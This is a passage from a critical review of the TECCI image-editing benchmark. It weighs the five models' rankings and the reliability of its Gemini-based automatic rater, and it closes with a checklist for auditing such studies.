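GPT Image 1.5 did better in votes collected outside TECCI. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's editing leaderboard, the model's "high" version ranked first with 1270 points, ahead of Nano Banana Pro with 1250 and Nano Banana 2 with 1243. By September 2026, the three were within nine points of each other and had overlapping rank ranges, with Seedream more than 40 points behind them. These votes support TECCI's near tie between the Nano Banana models and their lead over Seedream, but not the gap of 62 to 84 points between GPT Image 1.5 and the Nano Banana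 models in TECCI's own votes.

The pictures and instructions differed, and the model's settings may also have mattered. OpenAI's *Create image edit*, a reference page for developers, describes an "input fidelity" setting that controls how closely the model matches the source picture. For GPT Image 1.5, the setting can be high or low and defaults to low. If TECCI used the default, the 9.6% may reflect that setting more than what the model can do.

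Developers' reports conflict on this point. In the forum thread *Gpt-image-1.5 decreased image render quality?*, the developer of a property-photo app complained of distorted furniture and later reported that setting input fidelity to high had fixed it. In another thread, *GPT-Image-1.5 rolling out in the API and ChatGPT*, a developer who had left the setting out complained that OpenAI charged for high fidelity anyway. Running about 100 of TECCI's instructions at both settings would show how much input fidelity matters.

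"Best" also means only the best of the five models tested. Agrawal and colleagues selected them from Arena's leaderboard of 1 May 2026. On 12 May, an OpenAI model led that leaderboard by 74 points, equivalent to winning about 60% of the votes against the runner-up. It was probably GPT Image 2, which came out in April and is not in TECCI.

### The automatic rater's 74.7%

TECCI's automatic rater is the language model Gemini 3 Flash. It scores each edit five times on the same three criteria, and the software averages the scores. According to the paper, the rater matches the human overall score with 74.7% accuracy.

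That overall score is a pass or a fail, so the figure appears to be the share of edits on which the automatic rater and the human panel gave the same label. But only 16.9% of the edits in the human study passed, so a program that always answered "fail" would agree with the panel 83.1% of the time.

The automatic rater is probably better than this comparison suggests. Its alpha with human raters averages 0.549 for instruction following, 0.524 for preservation and 0.607 for visual quality. With that level of agreement, its scores would normally match people's on roughly 80% of pass/fail labels, so the 74.7% may measure something else. It may come from the raw scores, which had a different distribution from people's and which Agrawal and colleagues later rescaled to the human mean and spread. Or it may be an average of the pass/fail accuracy for the three criteria, in which case always answering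 "fail" would score about 64%. Neither the paper nor the project page explains the calculation, so the figure cannot be used as evidence of accuracy.

The paper describes the automatic rater as agreeing with people about as well as people agree with each other. On visual quality, its agreement with people is higher, at 0.607 against 0.556 between people. This may be the unfair comparison from the previous section. If the 0.607 measures agreement with the panel's average, another human rater should reach about 0.69.

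A more useful test is whether the automatic rater finds the same differences between models:

| Model | Overall success, people | Overall success, automatic | Instruction following, people | Instruction following, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 22.3% | 19.8% | 46.0% | 59.5% |
| Grok Imagine Pro | 20.0% | 19.3% | 46.9% | 60.1% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 19.7% | 19.5% | 45.6% | 65.9% |
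| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 16.7% | 18.6% | 41.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 5.7% | 4.7% | 42.0% | 55.4% |

The automatic figures cover all 7,550 instructions and the human figures only 1,315, so small differences are expected. Still, the gap between Nano Banana Pro and Seedream shrinks from 5.6 points in the human figures to 1.2 in the automatic ones, which is within the margin of error even with the larger sample. The automatic rater clearly separates only GPT Image 1.5 from the rest. These results do not show that it can rank the other four, although the paper calls it a robust indicator for ranking models.

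The automatic rater's errors also vary by model. It raised the instruction-following rate by about 13 points for four of the models but by 20 for Nano Banana 2. Nano Banana 2 and the rater both belong to Google's Gemini family, but so does Nano Banana Pro, which gained no more than its competitors. This suggests a bias towards one model's edits rather than towards Google's models in general.

A stronger judge would not necessarily fix this. When Narayanan replaced a small automatic judge of news summaries with one 64 times larger, the average correlation with the expert panel rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowd workers stayed close to zero. Any report of a judge's accuracy therefore needs to describe the people it was compared with.

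### Which claims hold up

| Claim | Assessment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 has the lowest overall success rate | Supported for the settings tested | It is 11 points behind the next model |
| Nano Banana Pro is the best model overall | Unsupported as a general claim | Its lead in ratings is within the margin of error, and voters slightly preferred Nano Banana 2 |
| The Nano Banana models do best side by side | Supported among these five | They lead the others by at least 33 Elo points |
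| Seedream is last | Depends on the question | It is last in votes on the hand-written instructions, level with GPT Image 1.5 on the automatic ones, and fourth in ratings |
| Models follow instructions better than they preserve the picture | Depends on the pass mark and wording | The direction is the same for all five, but leaving out GPT Image 1.5 cuts the average gap from 11.5 points to 6.2 |
| Hand-written instructions are harder | Probably true | All five models did worse on them, though the difference is clear only for Grok and Seedream |
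| Architecture and nature are the hardest categories | Plausible but uncertain | Each has only 30 photographs with automatic instructions |
| The automatic rater can rank models | Unsupported, except for GPT Image 1.5 | It nearly erases the differences among the other four |

### A checklist for auditing a study

1. **Count everything.** Find the number of photographs, instructions, ratings per edit and people in the rater pool. If the size of the pool is missing, treat the published margins as too narrow.
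2. **Identify the coefficient.** Check which version of alpha the paper uses, whether it pools models or criteria, and whether it describes one rater or a panel's average.
3. **Look for filtering.** Find out whom or what the researchers removed, on what grounds, and whether the ranking changes without the filter.
4. **Calculate the margin on each gap.** Use differences on the same instructions, keep edits of the same photograph together, allow for the choice of raters, and correct for the number of comparisons.
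5. **Move the pass mark.** If a slightly different threshold changes the winner, the study has not established one.
6. **Compare the questions.** Check whether ratings by criteria and overall preferences give the same order. If they don't, use the result that is closest to your own purpose.
7. **Check the models.** Note their versions, settings and release dates, and look for strong competitors that the study left out.
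8. **Test the automatic judge against a constant answer.** Then compare the gaps it finds between models with the gaps that people find.
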